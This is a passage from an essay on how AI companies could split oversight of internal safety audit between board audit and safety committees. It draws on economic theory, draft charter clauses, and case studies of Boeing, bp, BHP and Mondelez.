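Safety committees have existed for only a few years, and some began with members who could not have supervised auditors independently. OpenAI's committee, formed in May 2024, included its chief executive, Sam Altman, its chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). A safety audit would have examined the work of nearly all of them. Fortune (2024) noted then that Altman's role on the committee could attract scrutiny. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent board committee led by Kolter and did not name Altman as a member.

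If internal audit had reported to the original committee, the auditors would have answered partly to management while appearing to answer to the board. Stock exchange rules would not stop a board from recreating this arrangement, so the committee's charter should bar executives from membership, and preferably also anyone who has recently run the company's safety work.

Many AI companies would first have to create a safety committee. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver 90% for oversight by a board risk committee. Anthropic, which now has a safety and risk committee, got 25% because its framework involved the board but not a risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. These scores reflect published policies, so a company could have a committee that its framework doesn't mention.

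Directors chosen for their technical knowledge may never have supervised an auditor. The four people OpenAI named to its safety committee in September 2024 were a machine-learning professor, a technology company's chief executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. The general counsel has probably attended many audit committee meetings, but none of these descriptions includes running or overseeing internal audit. Directors without that experience might not realise that a chief audit executive who presents only good news could be under pressure from management, or that a remedy marked "in progress" for the third time probably needs a deadline.

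A safety committee's lack of audit experience is easier to fix than an audit committee's lack of AI knowledge, because former audit committee chairs from other companies are much easier to find than AI experts with no ties to the company. Susan Coleman of GoPro told Tapestry Networks that her team hires experts in the subject under audit and then adds an auditor to "bring the audit mindset". A board could do the same by adding a former audit committee chair to its safety committee.

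## Shared reporting lines and combined committees

An AI company can divide the powers of the functional reporting line between the two committees, merge the committees, or give all the powers to the full board. People call all of these arrangements "shared reporting", but in some of them one committee can settle a disagreement about the auditors' work, while in others nobody can.

### Six designs

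- Audit committee leads: one internal audit function serves both committees. The audit committee sets the budget and hires, pays and removes the chief audit executive. The safety committee approves the safety part of the plan and receives safety audit reports directly from the auditors.
- Powers divided by subject: there is still one function, but the safety committee holds every power over safety audit and the audit committee holds the rest. They have to share the powers over the chief audit executive, who works for both.
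- Two audit functions: each committee has its own auditors, with a separate head, plan and budget.
- Combined committee: the same directors oversee the accounts, the models and all of internal audit.
- Full board: internal audit reports to all the directors, and neither committee directs it.
- Shared members: the audit committee keeps every power, but at least one director sits on both committees, and the two meet jointly to discuss safety audits.

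In the table, "Audit" and "Safety" stand for the two committees.

| Power | Audit committee leads | Divided by subject | Two functions | Combined committee | Full board | Shared members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Audit, after consulting Safety | Both must agree | Each for its own team | Combined | Board | Audit |
| Plan | Safety for the safety part, Audit for the rest | Each for its own part | Each for its own team | Combined | Board | Audit, after a joint session |
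| Budget | Audit | Each for its own part | Each for its own team | Combined | Board | Audit |
| Appointment and removal | Audit | Both, jointly | Each for its own head | Combined | Board | Audit |
| Pay and appraisal | Audit, with Safety's opinion | Both, jointly | Each for its own head | Combined | Board | Audit |
| Results | Both for safety audits, Audit for the rest | Each for its own part | Each for its own team | Combined | Board | Joint session for safety audits, Audit for the rest |
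| Unresolved risk | Safety for model risks, Audit for the rest | Each for its own part | Each for its own subjects | Combined | Board | Audit, after a joint session |
| Quality | Audit | Both | Each for its own team | Combined | Board | Audit |

Only the two designs on the left are strictly split reporting. They differ most on the budget and the chief audit executive's job and pay. A private or Nasdaq-listed company could also reverse the audit-led design and have the safety committee lead.

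The profession's rules have only recently addressed such arrangements. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) shows that the 2024 Standards added the sentence that lets "board" mean several governing bodies.

### One auditor, two committees

Economists call someone who works for several parties at once a common agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) develops a general theory of such arrangements. One of its examples is a brand manager who answers to both the marketing and finance vice-presidents, each of whom has some control over the manager's pay. A chief audit executive who reports to two committees is in much the same position.

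In their model, several "principals" each offer the agent rewards that depend on results. They can see the results but not the agent's actions. The agent cares only about the total reward, so one principal can cancel another's offer. If the marketing vice-president adds a bonus for higher sales, the finance vice-president can offset it by cutting a different bonus whenever sales rise. The rewards settle only when neither would gain by changing the total again.

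Bernheim and Whinston proved that principals who act separately can do as well as principals who cooperate if the cooperating principals would lose nothing by being unable to watch the agent, as when the agent doesn't mind which task to do. Otherwise, acting separately generally makes the loss worse. Directors can easily see how many hours the auditors spent on safety, but not how hard they probed a biological test. Two committees are therefore more likely to get poor probing than the wrong number of hours.

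Part of the problem is free-riding. Suppose a thorough audit of how staff review AI-written code would protect both the accounts and the model safeguards. It would cost $80,000 and be worth $120,000 to the company, with half of that benefit in each committee's area. The committees should pay for it together. But each committee, deciding alone, would compare its own $60,000 benefit with the full $80,000 cost and leave the audit to the other. In the model, under some further assumptions about pay and effort, each of two principals counts only half of the gain from extra effort but all of the extra cost.

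The committees' conflicting wishes can also balance each other. In the earlier appraisal example, each committee was three times as good at recognising work on its own subject. If both appraisals count equally, each subject has a total weight of four, and the chief audit executive does best by dividing the 6,000 hours evenly. This is a good reason to give both committees a say, but it depends on honest appraisals. A safety committee that wanted more than 3,000 hours could exaggerate its praise for safety work, and the audit committee could respond in kind. The auditors would soon learn little from the appraisals about which work was good.

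The model assumes that the principals don't cooperate, but directors of the same company can talk to each other. Bernheim and Whinston treat shareholders who disagree about a company's goals as a single principal, because established procedures guarantee one decision about managers' pay. Two committees with a reliable way to reach one decision should avoid most of the problem too.

One remedy in *Common Agency* is an intermediary who receives the principals' offers and alone sets the agent's rewards. A lead committee can fill this role if the other committee gives it an opinion of the chief audit executive's work and the lead committee uses that opinion to appraise the executive and set their pay. The remedy works only if the principals do not deal with the agent directly. At an AI company, this restriction should apply only to pay and job security, since the safety committee needs to question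 the auditors in person.

### Who hires and dismisses the chief audit executive

If two committees share the power to remove the chief audit executive, the board has to decide whether one can act alone or both must agree. If each committee independently has a 10% chance of wanting a replacement in a given year, the executive has a 19% chance of losing the job that year when either committee can act alone, and a 1% chance when both must agree. Real committees would influence each other, which would bring the two figures closer together, but both rules would still have drawbacks. Letting either committee act alone gives the executive reason to avoid offending either one, while requiring agreement may keep the executive in the job for years after one committee has good grounds for complaint.

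Hiring has a similar problem. If the audit committee insists on an accountant and the safety committee on a machine-learning engineer, a four-person audit team may go months without a head. If the committees jointly controlled pay, each could offer its own bonus, which would recreate the contest in Bernheim and Whinston's model.

So the board should name a lead committee to make these decisions and settle conflicts over the plan. Alternatively, it could adopt a tie-break rule that sends deadlocked decisions to someone else, such as an independent chair of the board. Either arrangement is much better than none. A lead committee seems simpler, because a tie-break rule applies only after the committees have deadlocked, and until then the auditors would have to work for both.

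The safety committee still needs some protection, because the lead committee could dismiss a chief audit executive over a safety audit it found inconvenient. It would be enough to give the safety committee advance notice of the dismissal, the reasons for it, and the right to take the case to the independent directors before it takes effect. Giving the safety committee a veto would bring back joint control.

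### A dispute over 4,000 hours

Suppose the four auditors in the appraisal example have the same 6,000 hours to divide, and the safety committee wants 4,000 hours for safety audits. Financial-control testing is due and will take 4,500 hours, so the audit committee offers 1,500 for safety audits. Together, the two committees want 8,500 hours, 2,500 more than the auditors have.

If the audit committee leads, the chief audit executive gives both committees the same list of what 1,500 hours would cover. For example, those hours might cover checks on test dates and on access to model weights, but leave no time to check whether the biological tests work. The safety committee can reorder the list because it approves the safety part of the plan, but it can't make the list longer because the audit committee controls the budget.

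The two committees therefore have to negotiate. The audit committee could pay an outside firm for 1,500 hours of routine control testing, as Watsco does on a larger scale, and postpone 500 hours of work on low-risk financial controls. Safety audits would then get 3,500 hours, and the safety committee would have to postpone 500 hours of the work it requested.

If the audit committee refuses, it can use its authority as lead committee to set safety work at 1,500 hours. This is quick and makes clear who decided, but it favours the audit committee. The IIA requires the chief audit executive to tell the board what will suffer when resources fall short, so the directors should at least learn that nobody was checking the biological tests. A minimum number of safety hours and a right of appeal would give the safety committee more bargaining power.

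If the board has divided the powers by subject, each committee can validly approve its own plan. The chief audit executive then has instructions for 8,500 hours of work and staff for 6,000. Cutting both plans by the same proportion would give safety about 2,800 hours and finance about 3,200. But under that rule, a committee can get more hours by asking for more than it needs. If the safety committee had asked for 6,000 hours, it would have got about 3,400.

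Financial testing would also be 1,300 hours short, with a legal deadline approaching, so the chief audit executive would probably end up giving it the full 4,500 hours. The safety committee would then have every power over safety audit but only the 1,500 hours that the audit committee had offered.

Dividing the powers by subject helps the safety committee only if the committee also gets money. It would do better if the full board gave it its own budget for 4,000 hours of audit work. The auditors would have 2,000 hours left for finance, and the audit committee would have to buy the other 2,500 from outside. The board would then be settling the dispute through the annual budget, and at a company like Anthropic, executives have votes on the board.

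With two audit functions, the same argument happens once, when the board sets their budgets, and each head then has only one committee to satisfy. Work that concerns both functions, such as reviewing access to shared computer systems, is a harder problem. Each team may leave it to the other, or both may ask the same engineers for the same records. Under the IIA's model charter, the chief audit executive coordinates with other assurance providers and takes any failure to coordinate to senior management and, if necessary, the board. The board would do better to assign the shared systems to one team from the start.

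### Auditors who report to several bodies

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Audit Tiptoes the Line Between Audit and Risk Management* (2019), a newsletter issue for directors and executives, gathered opinions on whether a chief audit executive can report to both an audit and a risk committee. Tom McLeod, who had reported to both at the mining company Rio Tinto in the early 2010s, thought the arrangement worked and said he knew what he had to discuss with each committee. When a company combines the two committees, he said, "there's not a clear understanding of the delineation".

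Richard Anderson, who chaired the risk committee of the British payments company Pay.UK and also sat on its audit committee, took the opposite view. He saw risk management as thinking about the several futures a business might face, and as quite distinct from audit. He also argued that auditors "should not be developing or running" the tools a business uses to manage its risks. He thought the business should build the tools and the auditors should test them.

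Auditors at an AI company could easily end up checking a control they built. If they wrote a program to flag late tests, the safety committee would want the research staff to use it too, and it would become a control once the staff relied on it. An audit committee would probably notice the conflict sooner, because it has more experience of keeping auditors out of operations. McLeod expected companies to eventually merge audit and risk management into one assurance function, and expected auditors to become less independent.

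McLeod's account suggests that for dual reporting to work, the auditor needs to know in advance which subjects belong to which committee. But it is one person's description of his own job, so it can't show that dual reporting usually works.

The head of internal audit at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reports to the Director-General, the governing board of the pension fund, and the audit committee. CERN's *Head of Internal Audit*, a job notice from 2020, describes a service of three internal auditors, about the size of the team Schuett proposes. The audit committee reviews the team's plan, and then the Director-General and the pension fund's board each approve their own part, so even a very small team can have a plan with two approvers.

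The terms of reference that CERN (2023) adopted for its audit committee give the committee more of an advisory role than control over internal audit. The committee approves the internal audit charter, receives the audit reports and tracks remedies. But it only makes recommendations about the audit plan, comments on resources, and advises the Director-General and others on hiring and releasing the head of internal audit. An AI company shouldn't copy these limits, because they leave an executive with a lot of power over the organisation's auditor.

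It is also usually clear which plan a CERN audit belongs to, because the pension fund has its own management and governing board. Finance and model safety overlap much more, so an AI company would need a rule for shared subjects. For example, any audit that touches a safeguard could count as a safety audit, even if the accounts use the same system.

### Merging the committees

Combining the audit and safety committees removes the need to divide responsibilities between them and the possibility that they will disagree. This would suit a small board like Anthropic's, where the two committees may overlap anyway.

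The main risk is overloading the audit committee. *Are Audit Committees Overloaded?* compared audit committee charters with restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Companies whose charters emphasised overseeing financial risk management had worse financial reporting by this measure. The effect was weaker where the committee had more directors to share the work. This is a correlation, and companies with troubled finances may give their audit committees more to do. But financial risk is fairly close to an audit committee's ordinary work, so model safety would probably distract it more.

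Bank boards offer some evidence about keeping committees separate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required large American banks to have a risk committee. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that banks which set one up because of the law did not become less risky afterwards. Banks that had done so voluntarily were less risky, especially if the committee's members knew more about risk. Their shares had fewer extreme losses, but more everyday volatility.

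The same researchers interviewed committee chairs, who reported spending about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters. But none of the chairs whose boards had acted because of the law wanted to return risk oversight to the audit committee, though chairs may overrate their own committees. For an AI company, the banking results suggest that who sits on a safety committee matters more than whether one exists. A combined committee with two capable safety specialists could well oversee safety audits better than a separate committee with none.

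James Lam, who chaired the risk committee of the broker E*TRADE, gave the Institute of Internal Auditors a less measurable reason to keep the committees separate. He said the audit committee is "paid to think inside the box" because detailed rules govern its work, while a risk committee has to imagine risks the rules don't cover. A company that merges them should at least reserve part of every meeting for safety, and put it first on the agenda at some meetings so that discussion of the accounts doesn't take all the time.

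### Reporting to the full board

In a survey for Corporate Board Member's *Remaking risk oversight* (2026), 60% of respondents said their board had given risk oversight more time on the full board's agenda over the previous two years. Only 14% said it had set up new committees for particular risks such as cybersecurity or AI.

In a 2017 Board Agenda article, researchers summarised their own study of how involved boards were in overseeing risk. Boards were most involved when the company had formally given the job to both the full board and one of its committees. A dedicated risk committee alone made no significant difference. The study doesn't establish that more involved directors made better decisions, but it supports having a committee examine safety audits in detail and the full board discuss the main results, rather than leaving the work to either alone.

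The full board is poorly suited to supervising auditors month to month. Executives who sit on it would have to leave before the chief audit executive could speak freely, and a large group can't easily negotiate an audit plan or write an appraisal. But the board is the natural place for appeals, because it created both committees and can overrule either. Executives should not vote on appeals, since the dispute may well be about their own work.

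### Directors who sit on both committees

The most direct research on overlapping members comes from banks. In *Board Risk Committees and Audit Pricing*, Hines, Masli and colleagues (2015) studied the fees that American-listed banks paid their outside auditors between 2003 and 2011. Banks with a risk committee paid more on average, but among them, those whose risk and audit committees shared members paid less. Overlap may have improved oversight, so that outside auditors saw less risk and charged less, or directors serving on two committees may have demanded less audit work. Fees alone don't show which explanation is right.

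Some directors serve on both the audit and the compensation committee. *Does overlapping membership on audit and compensation committees improve a firm's financial reporting quality?* covered non-financial companies in the S&P 500 from 2003 to 2005. Companies with overlap had better financial reporting, judged by how little their profits depended on accounting estimates that managers can adjust. Reporting quality rose with overlap up to a point and then fell, so a moderate amount seems best. Habib and Bhuiyan (2016) also found better reporting at Australian companies with overlap, but the benefit shrank when the shared directors owned more shares.

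The idea behind this research is that directors who set bonuses know which figures managers are tempted to inflate. A safety committee member may similarly know which tests the research staff were hurrying to finish before a release, and could tell the audit committee where to look. The comparison is rather loose because these studies measured the quality of accounts, and nobody has a similar measure for safety audits.

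An AI company with enough directors could start by having one director sit on both committees, preferably someone who owns few shares in the company and chairs neither committee. If most members sit on both, the company effectively has one combined committee.

Joint sessions let members of both committees hear the same explanation from the chief audit executive, but they need a voting rule. If an audit committee of four and a safety committee of three vote as one body, the audit committee can win every disagreement. It is better for the committees to discuss matters together and vote separately, each on the decisions within its own powers.

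### Charter clauses for an audit-led split

The IIA's model charter gives each power to "the board", and a company may leave these powers out if its audit committee's charter already lists them. With two committees, that would invite contradictions. The internal audit charter should name the committee that holds each power, and both committees' charters should match it. For the audit-led design, the clauses could read as follows, with numbers that each company would adjust:

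1. The audit committee appoints, pays, appraises and removes the chief audit executive. It asks the safety committee for a written opinion before each appointment and each yearly appraisal.
2. The chief audit executive prepares one audit plan with a separate safety part. The safety committee approves the subjects, scope and order of the safety audits, and any later change to them. Any audit that touches a model safeguard belongs in this part.
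3. The plan reserves at least 2,000 hours a year for safety audits. The audit committee may use those hours for other work only if the safety committee agrees.
4. If the committees disagree about hours, staff or money, they meet within ten days. If they still disagree, the audit committee decides within five days and gives its reasons in writing. The safety committee may appeal to the independent directors, whose decision is final.
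5. The chief audit executive sends every safety audit report to both committees on the same day. Managers may correct facts and add a reply, but may not change the conclusions. The audit committee's copy may omit details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.
6. The safety committee meets the chief audit executive without managers at least four times a year. Either may call an extra meeting.
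7. If managers accept a model risk that the chief audit executive considers too high, the safety committee decides what to do. If it took part in the decision under dispute, the independent directors decide instead.
8. The audit committee commissions and receives any audit of the safety committee's own work.
9. The audit committee gives the safety committee ten working days' notice, with reasons, before it removes the chief audit executive or cuts their pay. If the safety committee objects, the independent directors decide before the change takes effect. In a case of suspected misconduct, the audit committee may suspend the chief audit executive on full pay in the meantime.
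10. Only directors who are independent of management may vote on any of these matters.

The reserved hours in clause 3 matter most in the dispute over 4,000 hours, because they raise the audit committee's lowest possible offer from 1,500 to 2,000. To provide them, the company has to pay an outside firm for 500 hours of financial testing or postpone that work. If the minimum were too high, auditors would end up looking for safety work to fill it, so the two committees should review the figure each year.

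Clause 5 needs an annex listing which reports go to which committee, and how often. The IIA gives a similar list as an example of how a company can document communication between the chief audit executive, the board and senior management. An audit committee is most likely to resist clause 9, because that clause delays a decision the committee would otherwise make alone. If the company is listed on the NYSE, lawyers would also have to check that appeals to the independent directors leave the audit committee with the oversight role the exchange requires.

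## How other hazardous industries divide safety audit between committees

The aircraft maker Boeing, the oil company bp and the mining company BHP each have an audit committee and a separate board committee for safety. All three keep internal audit under the audit committee. Their safety committees see some of the auditors' work, and BHP's also has a say in what the auditors examine. At the snack maker Mondelez, the audit committee oversees safety as well as internal audit.

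| Company | Board committee responsible for safety | Its role in internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Aerospace Safety Committee | Oversees a safety plan that draws partly on internal audits |
| bp | Safety and sustainability committee | Receives regular updates on operational safety audits |
| BHP | Sustainability Committee | Recommends the safety part of the audit plan and reviews the results |
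| Mondelez | Audit committee | Oversees the whole function |

### Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's board had no safety committee when two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Under its charter (Boeing, 2014), the audit committee held much of the functional reporting line for internal audit. It approved internal audit's charter, reviewed its plan, budget and staffing, and met its head in private. It advised on hiring and removing the head but did not make the final decision.

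The charter lists 24 responsibilities, including ethics programs, cybersecurity and payments to foreign sales consultants, but none mentions aircraft safety. The charter did not stop the auditors from examining safety, but if they left it out of their plan, the directors reviewing the plan had no particular duty to ask why.

Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the case proceed under the duty of oversight. According to JD Supra, an important factor was that the board had made no committee specifically responsible for safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general, but the court noted that it did not regularly discuss aircraft safety. The court also thought the complaint supported a finding that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. As in the Blue Bell case, the shareholders had not yet proved their claims.

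The ruling is a good argument against leaving safety to an audit committee by default, but a weaker one against giving an audit committee a written duty to oversee safety and regular time to do it, because Boeing's audit committee had no such duty.

### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing (2019) announced a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in September 2019, after an independent review. The announcement came six months after the second crash and two years before the court's ruling, so the board was responding to the crashes rather than the ruling.

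Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires the committee to have at least three independent directors, with knowledge of aviation, engineering or safety systems where possible. They review Boeing's safety and quality management systems, its development programs and its dealings with regulators. They can consult any employee and hire outside experts at Boeing's expense, but the charter gives them no power over the plan, budget or head of internal audit.

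The charter also lists the people who should be able to speak to the committee in private, including the chief engineer, the chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer. The head of internal audit isn't on the list, although the committee may add anyone. Boeing's *Proxy Statement* for 2026 lists the head of internal audit among the executives who regularly meet the *audit* committee in private.

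Some audit results do reach Boeing's safety committee through the company's Safety & Quality Plan, which the committee oversees. The plan takes account of internal audits, along with reports from airlines, employees and an expert panel of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. This route probably works well for problems that managers accept and plan to fix. It is less reliable for disputed findings, because directors who see only the plan may not learn what the auditors concluded.

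The committees are also connected through one director, David Gitlin, who sits on both, and through the full board, which receives the minutes of each. Boeing divides cybersecurity between the two committees. The audit committee oversees the company's own security, and the safety committee oversees threats to its aircraft and other products. Some incidents would still fall under both. For example, an intruder who altered design files on a company server could endanger an aircraft.

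Boeing has auditors outside its corporate audit function too. In its 2024 safety report, Boeing said it had moved an internal audit team from the quality department of its commercial aircraft business to the Chief Aerospace Safety Office to make the team more independent. The move presumably did so, since the auditors no longer worked for the department whose work they checked. But the safety office runs Boeing's safety management system, so the team would not be independent if it audited that system. Its results would also reach the board through an executive, whereas a true third line can report to the directors directly.

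The safety committee also advises on the selection and removal of an ombudsperson, who hears concerns from Boeing employees doing certification work delegated by the FAA. Managers may pressure these employees to approve a design. The committee therefore helps protect one person who can tell it about such pressure, but the ombudsperson is not an auditor.

The results so far are mixed. In January 2024, when Boeing's committee was more than four years old, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel during production and refitted it without its bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal. Nobody can tell whether Boeing would have had more such failures without the committee.

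Boeing has since introduced random audits of documented removals. These can show whether workers follow the procedure when they document a removal, but will not by themselves find a removal that nobody recorded. The auditors would also have to look for finished work that has no matching record. Similarly, an AI company's auditors would miss unlisted models if they checked only the models in the testing database.

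Boeing also reports that defects in 737 fuselages fell by an average of 45% between March 2024 and its 2026 proxy statement, and attributes the drop to more inspection points and a new approval process. The committee may have pressed for these factory-floor changes, but the figure doesn't measure the effect of a reporting line.

### bp

At bp, the audit committee monitors the integrity of internal audit, according to the company's description of its board committees. bp's annual report for 2025 lists the head of internal audit as a regular attendee of that committee's meetings. The safety and sustainability committee routinely receives updates on internal audit's work, mainly its operational safety audits. It also receives an annual report on the company's internal controls.

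The safety committee's regular attendees include the head of safety and operational risk assurance, whose work is roughly second-line. Its members can therefore compare the assurance team's account of a refinery with the auditors' account. If the assurance team says that maintenance is on schedule but the auditors found 30 overdue inspections, the directors know to ask more questions. An AI company could get the same benefit by sending its safety committee both the safety team's report on a model's safeguards and the auditors' report on the safety team's testing.

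bp's two committees had no members in common in 2025. They did receive combined updates on safety and sustainability at joint ventures that other companies operate. This seems a sensible subject to share, because bp has money at stake in these ventures but cannot simply order their staff to change a procedure.

bp had two of the oil industry's worst modern accidents: the explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, and the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, which killed 11. By 2017 its board had an audit committee and a separate safety, ethics and environment assurance committee, both of which appear in bp's *Corporate governance* report for that year. The division has therefore lasted for some time, but that does not establish that the accidents caused it.

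bp had 29% fewer serious process safety events, mostly unplanned releases of oil, gas or chemicals, in 2025 than in 2024. Four people working for bp died in 2025. One worked in a chain of petrol stations and shops, and the other three died in separate incidents while giving roadside assistance for TravelCenters of America, which bp had recently acquired. bp permanently stopped all highway roadside assistance at TravelCenters.

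The deaths had little to do with the hazards that the 29% figure measures. The safety committee knew of the general problem, having spent part of the year on how well acquired businesses were adopting bp's safety standards. Still, a company can improve on its best-known hazard while people die from one that gets less attention. An AI company might similarly audit its main model's biological tests carefully every year while a small acquired product runs with old safeguards.

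### BHP's shared audit plan

BHP has the most detailed public rules for dividing safety audit between two committees. Under its *Sustainability Committee Charter* (2024), the Sustainability Committee reviews the yearly plan for health, safety, environment and community audits and recommends it to the Risk and Audit Committee. That committee then evaluates and approves the whole internal audit plan (*Risk and Audit Committee Charter*, 2023). The Sustainability Committee later reviews the outcomes of the safety audits.

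The Risk and Audit Committee approves the hiring of the head of internal audit, evaluates that person's performance each year and meets them without other managers. A chief executive who wants to dismiss the head of internal audit must give the committee a written account of the circumstances and get its approval. Boeing's 2014 charter gave weaker protection, since Boeing's audit committee only advised on removal.

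BHP's arrangement resembles the design in which the audit committee leads, but its safety committee has less power over the plan because it can recommend the safety part but not approve it. In the earlier dispute over 4,000 hours of safety audits, a safety committee in this position could recommend all 4,000 and the audit committee could approve 1,500. Neither committee's charter reserves hours for safety or includes a procedure for settling such a disagreement. Both committees report to the full board after their meetings, so the safety committee could object there.

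BHP's Sustainability Committee likewise approves the hiring and dismissal of the head of health, safety and security after a statement from the chief executive. An AI company could easily give its safety committee the same power over its head of safety. That would protect the person most likely to object to a release, while the audit committee protected the person who checks whether the objections were handled properly. But the safety committee would be a less neutral judge of an audit of the safety team, because it would have approved the appointment of the team's leader.

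Every member of BHP's Risk and Audit Committee must be independent and financially literate. Members of its Sustainability Committee must be non-executive and skilled in health, safety, environment and community matters, but only a majority must be independent. If BHP moved its internal auditors to the Sustainability Committee without changing these rules, they would report to directors who know more about safety but don't all have to be independent.

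BHP's committees also differ slightly in their access to auditors. The Risk and Audit Committee has an explicit right of access to internal audit and a standing invitation for its head to attend meetings. The Sustainability Committee has a right of access to "personnel, records and senior management", which presumably covers internal auditors, but their head has no standing invitation. *Auditing and reporting*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises boards to have unrestricted access to internal and external auditors on health and safety, but doesn't recommend a particular committee. A safety committee that reviews audit outcomes should probably hear them from the auditor as a matter of course.

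### The Fundão dam

BHP already had a Risk and Audit Committee and a Sustainability Committee when the Fundão dam in south-east Brazil collapsed on November 5, 2015. The dam belonged to Samarco, a joint venture that BHP and the Brazilian mining company Vale owned in equal shares. The collapse released more than 40 million cubic metres of waste from an iron ore mine, killed 19 people, destroyed a village and polluted a river all the way to the Atlantic.

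The High Court of Justice's *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited & Anor* (2025) describes years of warning signs. In 2009 water began to erode the dam from inside, and engineers found that builders had never finished part of a drain. In 2010 inspectors found cracks in the concrete drainage channels. Repairs failed, and in 2012 Samarco moved part of the dam's crest back from its planned line with only a preliminary sketch as the design. Water seeped through that side of the dam several times in 2013, and cracks appeared. From about March 2014 an expansion of the mine's output sent much more waste to the dam.

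Australian Mining Review reports that the judge found the risk of collapse foreseeable and the decision to keep raising the dam imprudent. BHP said it intended to appeal.

According to Browne Jacobson, a law firm, the court found that BHP had also planned and carried out financial and technical audits of Samarco's operations from at least 2013. So a company with an audit committee, a safety committee and technical auditors still failed to prevent the disaster. But the court was deciding whether BHP was legally responsible, so its ruling doesn't establish that the dam would have survived if the auditors had reported to a different committee.

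The joint venture made oversight harder. Samarco had its own board, an operations committee and an audit sub-committee, and people from BHP and Vale sat on all three. BHP's iron ore business was responsible for Samarco, and the president of that business reported to BHP's chief executive. A technical warning could pass through most of these layers before it reached either of BHP's board committees. An AI company has a similar problem if another firm hosts its models or runs its safety tests. Its contract with that firm has to let its auditors examine the firm's records, whichever committee directs them.

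The judgment could also discourage such audits. The court treated BHP's audits of Samarco as part of the evidence that BHP had taken on responsibility for Samarco's risks, so a company worried about liability might decide that not auditing is safer. The directors overseeing internal audit should reject any advice to stop auditing, because stopping would not make a dangerous operation any less dangerous.

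### Mondelez

At Mondelez, which makes biscuits and chocolate, the audit committee oversees both the internal auditors' performance and the company's "safety priorities and goals", according to Mondelez International's *Audit Committee*. Its other responsibilities include financial reporting, the outside auditor, legal compliance, sustainability disclosures and cybersecurity. Mondelez trades on Nasdaq, which does not require it to put internal audit under the audit committee.

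With this arrangement, the same directors can weigh auditing a factory's safety against auditing its accounts without negotiating with a second committee. It would also answer part of the criticism of Boeing's board, since one committee has safety in its written duties. However, overseeing goals is fairly light oversight, because the directors could review a target for reducing injuries every year without asking the auditors whether factories count injuries correctly.

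A food company's committee can also manage with less specialist knowledge than an AI company's. Contamination and allergens are serious hazards, but laboratories have established tests for them, and a finance director can understand that a batch failed. Mondelez's arrangement is therefore a reasonable example to follow for governance-level safety audits, but a poorer one for audits of AI models, whose tests are much less settled.

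### How much the cases can prove

The law partly explains why Boeing, bp and BHP all leave internal audit with the audit committee. Boeing's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so its audit committee had to keep overseeing internal audit's performance even after the board created a safety committee. The UK's governance code favours the same arrangement for bp. The companies may also think this arrangement is best, but their choice is weak evidence that they do when the rules favour it.

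Boeing and BHP are also well known in this field because of disasters. A company that has gone 30 years without a serious accident attracts no judgment or official inquiry, so outsiders learn much less about how its committees work. If most such companies had the arrangement Boeing had before the crashes, it would look much less harmful. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

Even a good comparison would need many companies, because disasters are rare. Suppose a company with a poor reporting line has a 2% chance of a disaster each year, and a better line cuts this to 1%. Over ten years, 18% of the companies with the poor line would have at least one disaster, and about 10% of the others would. Researchers would need to follow roughly 240 companies of each kind for the full ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A handful of case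 studies therefore could not reveal even a benefit as large as halving the risk.

Researchers could get results sooner by counting smaller events, such as chemical leaks, late inspections or overdue remedies. bp's figure for process safety events is one such count. But companies change many things at once. Between 2019 and 2026 Boeing appointed ten new independent directors, created a safety office, replaced its chief executive and changed how it calculates bonuses. If its aircraft become safer, it will be very hard to work out how much the safety committee contributed, and harder still to isolate the effect of how that committee receives audit results.

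The documents have limits too. A charter lists what a committee may do, and companies write their own annual reports. Boeing's safety committee met 16 times in 2025 and its audit committee 11 times, so both were at least active, but an outsider can't tell from those counts whether anyone asked a difficult question. Lawsuits provide better evidence of that because courts look at minutes and emails, but these lawsuits mostly follow disasters.

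The assurance firm DNV, which has inspected safety management at many companies, found that internal audit at some high-hazard organisations had no competent safety auditor, so nobody independent checked whether the safety manager was doing the job properly (Jenkins, 2018, *Three lines of defence*). In extreme cases, the board did not understand the risks the organisation was running. DNV attributed one client's overconfidence in its own safety to a weak third line.

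DNV sells safety assurance, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, and Jenkins gives no figures. But it is plausible, and it suggests that the choice of committee matters less than whether the auditors know the subject. A safety committee that directs four accountants would get poor safety audits, while an audit committee with two good machine-learning auditors might get useful ones if its members could understand the results.

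### What an AI company could copy

AI companies could easily adopt BHP's way of preparing the audit plan. In the hypothetical case of the late biological tests, the safety committee would recommend that auditors check the testing records, and the audit committee would approve this as part of the whole plan. An AI company should probably go further than BHP and let the safety committee approve the safety part, as in the audit-led design. Its finance directors don't have the decades of accident records that help those at a mining company judge which audits matter most.

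bp's practice of sending operational safety audits to the safety committee is worth copying at any AI company, since it costs almost nothing. Boeing's list of people who can speak to the safety committee in private would also be useful, with the chief audit executive added to it.

BHP asks members of its Sustainability Committee to visit a site at least once a year where practicable, and to talk to employees without senior managers present for part of the visit. Directors of an AI company could do the same with the staff who run its evaluations. An engineer who would never write to the board might tell a visiting director that the team had two days for a test that needs two weeks. The director could then ask internal audit to check whether this was true and how often it happened.

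All three safety committees also advise on the safety part of executives' pay. At an AI company, the safety committee could recommend a lower bonus for a head of research whose staff repeatedly tested models late. This would give managers a reason to fix problems quickly, but also to argue harder with the auditors over every finding. The committee would do better to base the bonus on overdue remedies than on the number of findings, so that managers don't lose money for helping the auditors uncover a problem.

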